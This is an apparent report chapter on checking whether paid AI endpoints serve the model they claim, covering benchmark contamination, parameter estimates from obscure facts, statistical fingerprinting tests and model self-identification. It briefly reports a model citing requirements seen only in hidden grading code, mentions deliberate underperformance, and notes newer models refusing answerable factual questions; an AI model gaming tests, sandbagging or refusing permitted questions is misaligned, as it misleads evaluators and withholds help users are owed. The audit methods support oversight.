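All these calculations assume that a right answer reflects ability. But a weak system can also score well because its training data included the test, a problem researchers call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Developers may collect the test file along with the rest of the web, copy its questions from blog posts and teaching materials, or add the questions deliberately to raise a score. Filtering out exact copies doesn't remove paraphrases or translations.

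*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of leaked test questions. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model continue writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched the original. By that standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of the school mathematics test GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set from which GPQA Diamond comes. It also copied the typo "examble" from one HumanEval problem.

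The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while the two least affected models lost less than 2 points each. This correction is too harsh to give a fair ranking, because a model may be able to solve a question it has memorised. ERNIE's adjusted score on GSM8K, for example, is only 17%. ERNIE's true ability probably lies between the two averages.

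Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using its questions, by training it on similar tasks or tuning it to the expected format. The same study compared results on 89 programming tasks with results on slightly altered versions. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate dropped from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. It is more difficult to explain innocently why, on 9 of 63 tasks from a different test, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned requirements that existed only in the hidden grading code. Its predecessor did so on 1 of 63. An automatic judge made both counts.

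Contamination doesn't always change how models rank. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed versions of Llama 2 7B that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. After correcting for differences in difficulty, these models scored an average of 18.7 percentage points higher on the original questions than on paraphrases because of the leak. Among 47 public models, however, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Contamination had apparently raised most scores by similar amounts.

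That is reassuring about the public models in the study, from the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, but less so for someone comparing two particular systems, because one may have trained on the test and the other not. An advantage of 18.7 points would more than cancel the 11-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on AIME. Rewording the questions is only a partial defence. Xiao and Cheng's main check missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, and only a comparison with newly written questions detected them.

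New questions are therefore safer. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on recent competitions, found that many models did 10% to 20% better on AIME 2024 than their results on the newer AIME 2025 would suggest. *MathArena* also found that problems similar to 8 of those in AIME 2025 were already online, though most were easy and made little difference to the results. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B came out before the 2025 competition, so neither could have trained on its published questions. A model released in late 2026 could have, so a tester would need more recent questions. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, two tests that *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) describes, keep collecting newly released questions and programming problems for this reason.

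A tester can also keep the questions private. *M-GATE* publishes its leaderboard but not its test set, since nobody can undo contamination. But outsiders then can't check the questions. Privacy also weakens with use, because the operator of an endpoint can store everything that a tester sends. The software firm should save some of its bugs for a later test and never send their solutions.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

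Most graded tests measure what a system can work out. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead measures how many obscure facts a system remembers, and uses the result to estimate how many parameters it has. Better training can make a small model reason like an older, larger one. But a model can't work out the year a minor museum opened by reasoning, so it has to store that fact in its weights. Studies that Li cites estimate that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits of knowledge per parameter.

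The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li assigned them with the help of six models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question's tier depends on the smallest of these models that can answer it, and the last tier holds questions that none of them could. Many questions ask when an institution opened, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Another language model marks the answers. Li then fitted a line to the results of 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

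accuracy = α × log₁₀(number of parameters) + β

Accuracy rises by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, so α is 0.159. Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the point on the line that matches the model's accuracy.

Li checked the method by removing each model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 86% of predictions were within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction range extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so the estimate of about 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5 has a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. A few errors were much larger. The method estimated 490 billion parameters for Nemotron-70B and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

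Ordinary tests are worse guides to model size. Among 30 models with published GPQA Diamond scores, size explained 52% of the variation in those scores and 90% of the variation in Li's scores. At any given size, GPQA scores have risen by about 2 points a month, while recall of obscure facts has hardly changed. A good GPQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model is large.

The estimates depend heavily on how Li scores the answers. The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. In the blog post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, whose wrong guesses would otherwise have given them negative scores on some tiers. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong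 answers. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that different scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper, the source of the figures above, drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 flawed questions. It estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range reflects the uncertainty better, but it is wide enough to include both earlier estimates.

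Search tools are another problem, because a small model with web access could look up the facts. Li doubts that the tested models did so, since none answered more than about 28% of the most obscure questions. This is a reasonable inference about those models, but a reseller could easily add a search tool to a cheap model.

A sparse mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token, but it can store facts in the others too. Among 41 such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, while active parameters explained only 41%. The cost of generating a token depends largely on the active parameters, so a sparse model can look large on this test and still be cheap to run.

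The method can catch crude substitutions. On Li's line, a model with 8 billion parameters would score about 42 points below Fable 5. But the method could not separate GPT-4.1 from Grok-3, which scored 77.2% and 76.8%. A tester with a reference can compare answers to obscure questions directly, without estimating size, which is how Fang and colleagues recognise a particular model.

### Success is stronger evidence than failure

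Suppose a strong system solves a problem in half its attempts and a weak one never does. One correct solution rules out the weak system, but one failure only doubles the odds that the system being tested is the weak one, because the strong system also fails half the time. Ten failures in independent attempts would multiply those odds by 1,024, but only if nothing except a lack of ability could cause them.

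Success is stronger evidence of capability than failure is of its absence, as long as the problem is new, the answer is hard to guess and the system can't look it up. Showing that a system succeeds reliably takes more than one problem. A system that solves 20 out of 20 has a true success rate of at least 86% on problems of that kind, at 95% confidence.

A tester who sets an extremely hard problem should expect the system to fail, which would reveal almost nothing. A single solution would prove a lot, though, and Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Wang also recommends looking at how a system reached its solution, since marking a long attempt only as right or wrong discards most of the evidence.

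Failures have many possible causes. A prompt that suits one system may handicap another. Grynets and colleagues tested the same change on three deployments that classify users' requests. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on the first, fell by 3.4 on the second and stayed the same on the third. A system may also run out of time, lack a tool it needs or reach a limit on answer length. It could also underperform deliberately, which scores alone might not reveal.

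Refusals can make a system look ignorant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's test, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In one of the harder tiers, the older model declined to answer 15% of the questions and the newer one 85%. The newer model may well have known many of the answers, though Li notes that the test can't confirm this. Li therefore treats size estimates as lower bounds for models that often refuse.

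A tester comparing two models should match their prompts, tools, time and reasoning budgets as closely as possible to rule out some of these explanations. If the aim is to find out whether a service can do a job, the tester should instead use it as the seller provides it, because customers will face the same limits.

If the reseller's "Fable 5.2" fails to fix bugs that the official API fixes under the same requested settings, the firm can rule out its own prompts and questions as the main cause. It could then decide that the discount wasn't worth it without knowing what the reseller had changed.

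## Comparing repeated answers with a trusted reference

Comparing the distribution of a system's answers with the claimed model's can reveal much more than measuring only how much the answers vary. Suppose the claimed model picks 42 60% of the time when asked for a random number. An endpoint that picks 42 every time is more consistent than the claimed model, but it probably isn't running that model in the usual way. An endpoint that picks each number about as often as the claimed model does has passed a test that many other models would fail.

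A tester repeatedly sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the suspect endpoint and to a trusted reference. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers came from the same output distribution. To test it, the tester measures how much the two sets differ and calculates a p-value, the probability that two samples from a single distribution would differ by at least that much. Rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The test doesn't need an answer key, so the prompts can be questions with no right answer.

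Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so a tester can't measure how far a system differs from the reference by counting how often each answer occurs. Researchers have either measured the partial overlap between long answers or asked for answers short enough that counting works.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare long answers token by token. Their method needs a measure of similarity between two answers, known as a kernel. The one that worked best, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which both answers have the same token:

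k(*y*, *y*′) = number of positions *i* at which *y*ᵢ = *y*′ᵢ

If each word is one token, "red fox hides" and "red wolf hides" score 2, because their first and third words match. The test then compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets. The result is called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average k within the reference's answers) + (average k within the suspect's answers) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

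If both sets come from the same distribution, an answer should resemble the other set as much as its own, and the MMD should be close to zero. Suppose the reference gives the answers "red fox runs" and "red fox hides", while the suspect gives "red wolf hides" and "grey wolf hides". Answers from the same source match in two word positions, and answers from different sources match in one on average, so the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

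A permutation test shows whether that is surprising. The tester mixes all the answers together, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD, repeating this many times. If the source of an answer makes no difference, the original division should look like any other. The p-value is the share of divisions with an MMD at least as large as the original one. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways, and in this example the other two ways give an MMD of −1, so the p-value is one in three. Four answers can never give a p-value below 0.05, so a real test needs many more. A tester who can easily sample the reference can instead draw many new pairs of answer sets from it and see how large the MMD becomes by chance. Gao and colleagues used this method in their main experiments and found the same trends with permutations.

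For those experiments, they asked five models with public weights to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages. The answers were up to 50 tokens long and sampled at a temperature of 1. The reference ran at 32-bit precision, and the suspect was an altered copy of the same model. Some copies stored the weights at 4, 8 or 16 bits, while others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it would miss a typical alteration in nearly one audit in four. A kernel that counts only identical answers did worse, because a small sample may not contain any.

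The test had little power against the 16-bit copies, which is acceptable in an audit because 16 bits is a normal precision for serving a model. Gao and colleagues later tested 31 commercial endpoints, at less than $1 per audit. They compared each endpoint with a 32-bit and a 16-bit reference, and flagged it only if it differed significantly from both. An honest provider's endpoint matches at least one reference, so this rule keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit, but it also reduces the test's power.

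Replacing the whole model is easier to detect. The researchers compared 13 models, eight with public weights and five from OpenAI. The test had a power of 100% for every pair except those within the Llama family, where it was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B against Llama 3.1 70B and 76% for Llama 3 8B against Llama 3.1 8B. This exception matters because a seller could save a lot of money by replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with the 8-billion-parameter version. Two independent audits with a power of 75% would both miss the swap only 6% of the time, but an honest endpoint would have almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

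The test also detected further training. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and tested it on the unrelated Wikipedia prompts. After a single pass through the examples, the test flagged the model more than half the time.

The Hamming kernel compares answers one position at a time, so it can miss differences between two distributions. If the reference answered "red fox" and "grey wolf" equally often, and the suspect answered "red wolf" and "grey fox" equally often, the MMD would be zero, even though the two never gave the same answer. A low MMD therefore doesn't prove that two distributions are the same, although real models are unlikely to differ in exactly this way.

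### Ranking answers against a local copy

A tester who can run the claimed model locally can get by with one answer per prompt from the endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this in four steps:

1. Send a prompt once to the endpoint and 100 times to the local copy.
2. Score all 101 answers by how unlikely their tokens are. For each token, find its place in the local copy's ranking of possible next tokens and take the logarithm, then average over the answer. If four tokens rank 1st, 1st, 3rd and 1st, the score is (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0)/4, or 0.27.
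3. Find where the endpoint's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 70 of them, its rank is 0.70.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts and test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order. A different model will often choose tokens that the local copy ranks low, which pushes the endpoint's ranks towards 1. The researchers measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the ranks from lowest to highest and adds up the squared gaps between each rank *r*₍ᵢ₎ and the value it would have if all *n* were evenly spaced:

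ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎)²

The test needs the model's weights, because an ordinary API doesn't return the rank of every token. Nobody outside Anthropic could therefore use it on Fable 5.2, and testing a 70-billion-parameter model requires hardware that can run one. Its advantage is that the endpoint receives only 100 requests, all different. The researchers took theirs from real ChatGPT conversations, so a seller would struggle to recognise them as a test.

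Zhu and colleagues compared their method with the MMD test on quantized copies of three small models, allowing each test 100 answers from the endpoint. Each score below is a test's power averaged over endpoints that send from none to all of their requests to the quantized copy. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints at random would score 0.05.

| Quantized copy | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
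| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better on 4-bit copies, but neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit ones. Gao and colleagues had good results with 8-bit copies, though they used 250 answers instead of 100, made them longer, sampled at a higher temperature and never mixed in genuine answers. The copies hardest to detect may also be the least harmful, since the 8-bit copy Cai and colleagues tested did about as well as the original.

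The comparison also showed that the Hamming kernel is overly sensitive to spacing. On one commercial service, the MMD test flagged Mistral 7B in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Because the kernel compares texts position by position, one missing character shifts everything after it. Once the researchers restored the space, the MMD test flagged the model in 21% of trials. A tester should therefore standardise the spacing of all answers before comparing them.

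### One-word answers

If answers are short enough, they can be compared by counting how often each one occurs. Bruckner's census of 165 models covered 40 combinations of task and language. In the main part of the study, each model gave 30 answers per combination at a temperature of 1, or 15 if the model was expensive. A model's fingerprint is the resulting set of 40 frequency tables.

The answers were strongly skewed. In half the tables, the most common answer made up at least 71% of the total. The most common answers also differed between models. When asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, while GPT-4o's answers were split between 42, 37 and 57.

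Bruckner measures the gap between two frequency tables, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each table with their average, M:

JSD = ½ Σ P(*x*) log₂(P(*x*)/M(*x*)) + ½ Σ Q(*x*) log₂(Q(*x*)/M(*x*))

The divergence is 0 if the tables are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. Suppose a reference gives 42, 37 and 57 in 60%, 30% and 10% of its replies, and a suspect gives the same answers in 30%, 30% and 40%. The average of the two tables is 45%, 30% and 25%, and the divergence is 0.106.

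To test how well this tells models apart, Bruckner split each model's replies in half. The median divergence was 0.075 between halves from the same model and 0.489 between halves from different models. The first figure is above zero because small samples from the same distribution differ by chance.

An audit averages the divergence over all the questions and flags the endpoint if the average is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more substitutes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally common, so a lower rate means a better test. With all 40 combinations, it was 7.3%. At that threshold, the test wrongly flagged 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly passed 7.3% of impostors. Using fewer combinations made it less accurate:

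| Combinations of task and language | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

An audit with 16 combinations and 15 replies per combination takes 240 requests and costs a few cents at most. The entire census cost $34.44.

That is impressive for one-word answers, but a false-alarm rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing anyone. If 5% of endpoints served a substitute, about 60% of accusations would be false. A higher threshold would reduce that share, but the test would then catch fewer substitutes.

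Real audits may also be harder than the experiment. Each genuine trial compared two halves of one collection, so both halves had passed through the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUROC (here, the chance that an impostor looks more suspicious than a genuine endpoint) fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The impostors included every other model in the census, whereas a dishonest seller might choose a close relative of the claimed model. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before answering, arguing that reasoning changes the distribution being measured, so the error rates don't apply directly to a model like Fable 5.2.

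Another drawback of a fixed threshold is that it ignores sample size. The 0.106 in the example looks much closer to the typical value for one model than to the value for two, but whether it is suspicious depends on how many replies the tester collected.

### From counts to a p-value

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use distributional fingerprint auditing, a test that takes the number of replies into account. It repeats five simple prompts, three in English and two in Chinese. Each asks for a choice from a limited set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Replies that break the required format go into a separate category, because failing to follow instructions can also help identify a model.

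For each prompt, the tester compares the two endpoints' counts with Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The expected counts are those that each endpoint would have if both gave every reply in the same proportions. In the example above, with 50 replies from each endpoint, they are simply the averages:

| Reply | Reference | Suspect | Expected for each |
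|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 30 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 37 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 57 | 5 | 20 | 12.5 |

Each endpoint's count for 42 is 7.5 away from the expected count, which adds 7.5²/22.5 = 2.5 to χ², or 5 for the two together. The counts for 37 match exactly and add nothing. For 57, each endpoint adds 7.5²/12.5 = 4.5, or 9 together, so χ² is 14. With three possible replies, the statistic has 2 degrees of freedom, because two of an endpoint's counts determine the third. The p-value is *e*⁻⁷, or about 0.0009.

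With only 20 replies from each endpoint in the same proportions, χ² would be 5.6 and the p-value 0.06, too high to reject the null hypothesis. The Jensen–Shannon divergence would still be 0.106. The chi-squared calculation is an approximation that needs reasonably large expected counts, so a permutation test is safer if a prompt produces many rare replies.

The tester then has to combine five p-values into one verdict. Averaging them would hide strong evidence from a single prompt. If the other four prompts in the example were uninformative, with p-values of 0.5, the average would be 0.4. Miao and colleagues instead use the Cauchy combination test, which converts each p-value with a tangent function, takes the average *T* over the *J* prompts, and converts it back:

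*T* = (1/*J*) Σⱼ tan(π(0.5 − *p*ⱼ))

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, while 0.0009 becomes about 349. The average over five prompts is 69.8, which converts back to a combined p-value of 0.0046. This is roughly five times the smallest p-value, which allows for the number of prompts, and the audit would still reject the null hypothesis because of that one prompt. The formula also tolerates some dependence between prompts, which could arise if all the requests passed through the same server.

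However, the tangent also turns p-values close to 1 into large negative numbers. If one of the uninformative prompts had a p-value of 0.999 instead of 0.5, it would contribute −318, the combined p-value would rise to 0.051, and the endpoint would pass. Chance alone rarely produces such a high value, but the published algorithm assigns a p-value of 1 to any prompt for which all replies from both endpoints are identical. If applied literally, this rule would cancel any amount of evidence from the other prompts, so a tester should leave such prompts out.

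Miao and colleagues tested the method on 16 models from 10 families. They paired each claimed model with each of the other 15 as a substitute, for a total of 240 pairs. The reference was a stored set of 1,000 replies to each of five prompts. Each audit collected 50 new replies to each prompt, or 250 in total, and the researchers ran 1,000 audits for every pair.

When an endpoint served the claimed model, the average p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6, roughly what chance would produce. For most substitutions it was between 0.001 and 0.0001, even for some pairs of models from the same family, such as two Claude models. The researchers set a minimum p-value of 0.0001 for each prompt, so these results are close to the strongest possible. The evidence was weakest when Tencent's Hy3 answered in place of GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005.

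The study gives more detail for four of the claimed models, including the cost of an audit with 250 requests and of collecting the reference, which a tester can reuse:

| Claimed model | One audit | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | $0.003 | $0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 | $0.014 | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.035 | $0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.048 | $0.96 |

With 250 requests, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time for all four models. With 50 requests, it was correct 97.8% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. These percentages mostly reflect power, or how often the test catches imitations, because only one of the 16 systems behind each claimed model was genuine. A test that flagged every endpoint would have been correct 93.8% of the time, which is better than the result for GLM-5.3 with 50 requests.

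The method would cost more for Fable 5.2, which always reasons before it answers. Miao and colleagues turned reasoning off or down as far as each model allowed and limited replies to 1,024 tokens. With that limit, at Anthropic's prices, the output would cost at most about $10 for 250 requests and about $205 for a reference of 5,000 replies. A one-word choice should need far less reasoning than the limit allows. The software firm could start with a smaller reference, but it would have to match its settings to the reseller's as closely as possible, since even a small change of configuration can cause a rejection.

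### Longer random strings

A tester can get more information from each request by asking for a string of random symbols instead of a single symbol. In the IRIS study, Zhang and colleagues tried to tell apart six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With one coin flip per request, the AUROC stayed below 0.95 even after 48 requests. The best prompts for longer strings exceeded 0.95 with one request.

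The researchers also ran three other tests on strings of 16 random bits from the same models. With eight replies, the AUROC was 0.993 for Model Equality Testing and 0.726 for the rank-based test. The rank-based test normally spreads its requests over many different prompts, so a single repeated prompt may not suit it. FLIPS, which relies on random strings as IRIS does, had the highest score, 0.9999.

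*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for regulators who want to know whether a deployed system still has the configuration they audited. The tester asks a model for a random sequence made up of two repeated words, such as "car" and "sun", and converts the answer into zeros and ones. The tester then calculates 57 statistics for the sequence, including 31 from the US standards institute NIST's test suite for random-number generators. A classifier trained on sequences from known systems uses these statistics to identify the most likely source.

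The sequences are distinctive because most of the choices in them aren't really random. The researchers looked at the probabilities that models gave the two words at each step. For most word pairs, the two probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at less than a quarter of steps. At the other steps, one word was more than twice as likely as the other, so the model's own tendencies shaped the sequence more than the random draw did.

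The library of known systems contained 237 configurations of 25 models, which varied in temperature, system prompt and quantization. A few had been edited to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. FLIPS identified the right configuration 60% of the time from 8 sequences, 77% from 32 and 83% from 64. LLMmap, retrained for the same task, reached 33% at best. FLIPS rarely identified the wrong model, and most of its errors were between configurations of the same model.

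FLIPS did much worse with systems outside its library. When Richardeau and colleagues removed 10% of the configurations from the library, FLIPS recognised only 41% of samples from those configurations as unknown. Of the samples it labelled unknown, only 23% were. The test was difficult because most of the missing configurations closely resembled one still in the library. FLIPS did better when every missing configuration differed from the known ones in at least two respects.

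A seller could easily choose a substitute that isn't in a tester's library, which is a good reason to compare an endpoint directly with the claimed model, as Gao and colleagues and Miao and colleagues do. Their tests need no examples of the substitute, because they only check whether the endpoint's answers match the reference.

### Using earlier answers as the reference

A customer with no trusted source can at least check whether an endpoint has changed by comparing its answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, using the near-ties between tokens that also make answers vary at temperature zero.

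Suppose two tokens have equal scores, well above all others. At a temperature of 0.001, each has a probability of 50%. If a small change to the model raises one score by 0.005, that token's probability rises to 99.3% under the softmax formula. At a temperature of 1, the same change would raise its probability only from 50% to 50.1%, and a tester would need a very large sample to notice. If one token had scored clearly higher than the other before the change, the change would have had no visible effect at the low temperature.

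To find prompts with near-ties, the researchers send many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature allowed. They keep those that produce more than one first token, record how often each token appears, and repeat the measurement later. Finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tested. They estimate that the method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests. The method would not work on Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API, which rejects any temperature other than 1.

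Some APIs also report each token's log probability. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) average this value over repeated requests for a single token. Their test can detect one step of further training, and they estimate that it costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods.

Neither method shows that the endpoint was serving the claimed model when it was first measured. A reseller who has used the same substitute since then would pass every later check, while one who switched from the substitute to the genuine model would fail.

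### What the verdict means

Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the two output distributions differ on the prompts tested, unless the result is a false alarm. It doesn't show which system is more capable, because the test statistics stay the same when the two systems are swapped. In the worked example, swapping the reference and suspect columns would leave χ² at 14, and the MMD is also symmetric.

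A larger difference also doesn't reliably mean a larger gap in ability. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their scores on the coding test HumanEval. The MMD accounted for only 39% of the variation in the score differences. In one case, an endpoint wrote incorrect code and a 4-bit copy of the same model wrote nonsense. The MMD between them was large, although both failed nearly every problem.

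A rejection doesn't identify the cause either. Miao and colleagues point out that their test can't tell a substituted model from added search results, tools or other changes to the service. Such differences are common. The IRIS team could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model.

With enough replies, a test will also detect differences too small to matter. Suppose a reference gives three different replies 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and a suspect gives them 58%, 30% and 12% of the time. The p-value is 0.95 with 50 replies from each, but 0.005 with 5,000 from each. A tester should therefore report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

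Passing the test doesn't certify that an endpoint is genuine. Fang and colleagues define "SAME" to mean only that the audit found no more discrepancies than the reference's normal variation would explain. A pass is more reassuring if the test has high power against the substitutes a seller might plausibly use. If the software firm ran the five-prompt audit and got a p-value of 0.3, most of the full substitutions that Miao and colleagues tried would have produced a far lower value. The firm would have much less reason to rule out an 8-bit copy of the genuine model, which two of the tests above often failed to detect.

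## Identifying a model by its characteristic answers

Comparing two endpoints' distributions usually requires sending the same prompts many times. A tester can also look for particular answers that few other models would give. The most obvious question is what the model is called.

### Asking a model its name

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked each of 25 models ten times to identify itself. Only 20 of the 250 replies (8%) correctly named the exact model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini" all ten times, so repeating the question would have made a tester more confident in the wrong answer.

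A model asked for its name produces a likely answer based on its training data rather than looking the name up. That data contains a lot of text about well-known assistants and may contain little or no text about the model itself. Developers can teach a model its name in later training or state it in the system prompt, but a reseller can just as easily put a different name in the prompt. Training on another model's outputs can also pass on that model's name. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, give this as the usual reason for wrong answers, citing SOLAR-10.7B and OpenChat 3.5, two small public models that identified themselves as OpenAI's. *STEMMA* (2026) found that models naming the wrong developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

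In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, stopping at the first mistake. Seven models (26%) misidentified themselves. The researchers then found clear differences in the models' writing and concluded from these that the mistakes were hallucinations, not signs of copying. The differences are good evidence that these were not the same models under new names, but weaker evidence against copying, because a model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers could still write differently from ChatGPT.

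Models are often better at naming their family than their exact model. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never the exact model. This is compatible with the 8% above, since Yan and colleagues counted only exact answers. But a family name is little help to a customer who suspects that a cheaper model from the same family is answering.

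A wrong name can still help identify a model that gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi. A tester who already knew this could use the mistake to tell the two models apart.

### Matching replies against a library

LLMmap, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built, combines questions about identity with several other kinds. It works in four steps:

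1. Send the system eight fixed prompts. They include a request for bomb-making instructions, a question about the size of the model's training data and a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish.
2. Turn each prompt and each reply into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
3. Feed the eight pairs of embeddings into a small neural network, which condenses them into a single signature of 384 numbers.
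4. Compare the signature with a library of signatures from known models and report the closest match.

The researchers chose the eight prompts from a pool of about 50. A good prompt produces different replies from different models but similar replies from one model under different settings. Refusals work well because each model tends to phrase them in its own way, whatever the system prompt. The researchers added prompts one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the accuracy of the set.

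They trained the network on replies collected under many system prompts and temperatures. It learned to give similar signatures to two sets of replies from the same model and different signatures to replies from different models. LLMmap measures the similarity of two signatures, *u* and *v*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

If signatures had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would have a similarity of 0.

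The table gives the average accuracy with all eight prompts. The system prompts in these tests were not among those used in training.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose among 42 models with a classifier trained on all of them | 95% |
| Find the closest match in the library, with the network trained on all 42 models | 91% |
| Find the closest match for a model that is in the library but was not used in training | 81% |
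| Decide whether a model is in the library at all | 82% |

The third row shows the most realistic case, because users will keep adding new models to the library without retraining the network. Many of the mistakes were between closely related models. In the first task, the classifier was least accurate on Llama-3-70B, at about 85%, mainly because it confused the model with a version that another company had trained further.

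If the true model is missing from the library, LLMmap would name the most similar known model instead. To catch such cases, the researchers trained a second classifier on six statistics of the distances to all the library's signatures, such as their average and minimum. It was right 82% of the time on ten newer models, in a test where guessing would score 50%.

A tester can use LLMmap as an identity test by checking whether the claimed model is the closest match. Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 genuine endpoints, and 5 failed. That is a false-alarm rate of 31%, compared with 3% in Zhang and colleagues' controlled check. Fang and colleagues had added the 16 models to LLMmap's library without retraining its network, which probably explains part of the gap. They were also testing LLMmap as a rival to their own method, in a setting it wasn't designed for.

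### Favourite options

Yan and colleagues' method, CAPTA, would let a website identify the model behind a visiting AI agent by the model's arbitrary preferences. The website would present multiple-choice questions in place of the usual test for human visitors.

The wording of a question matters a great deal. When the researchers asked which animal was the most iconic symbol of Africa, four models chose the lion in all 20 attempts. They then asked the models simply to choose one African animal from the same six options:

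| Model | Choices in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | giraffe 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | elephant 18, giraffe 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | zebra 17, lion 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | lion 20 |

If all the models prefer one option, removing it can reveal differences between their next choices. CAPTA uses a language model to search for the options worth removing.

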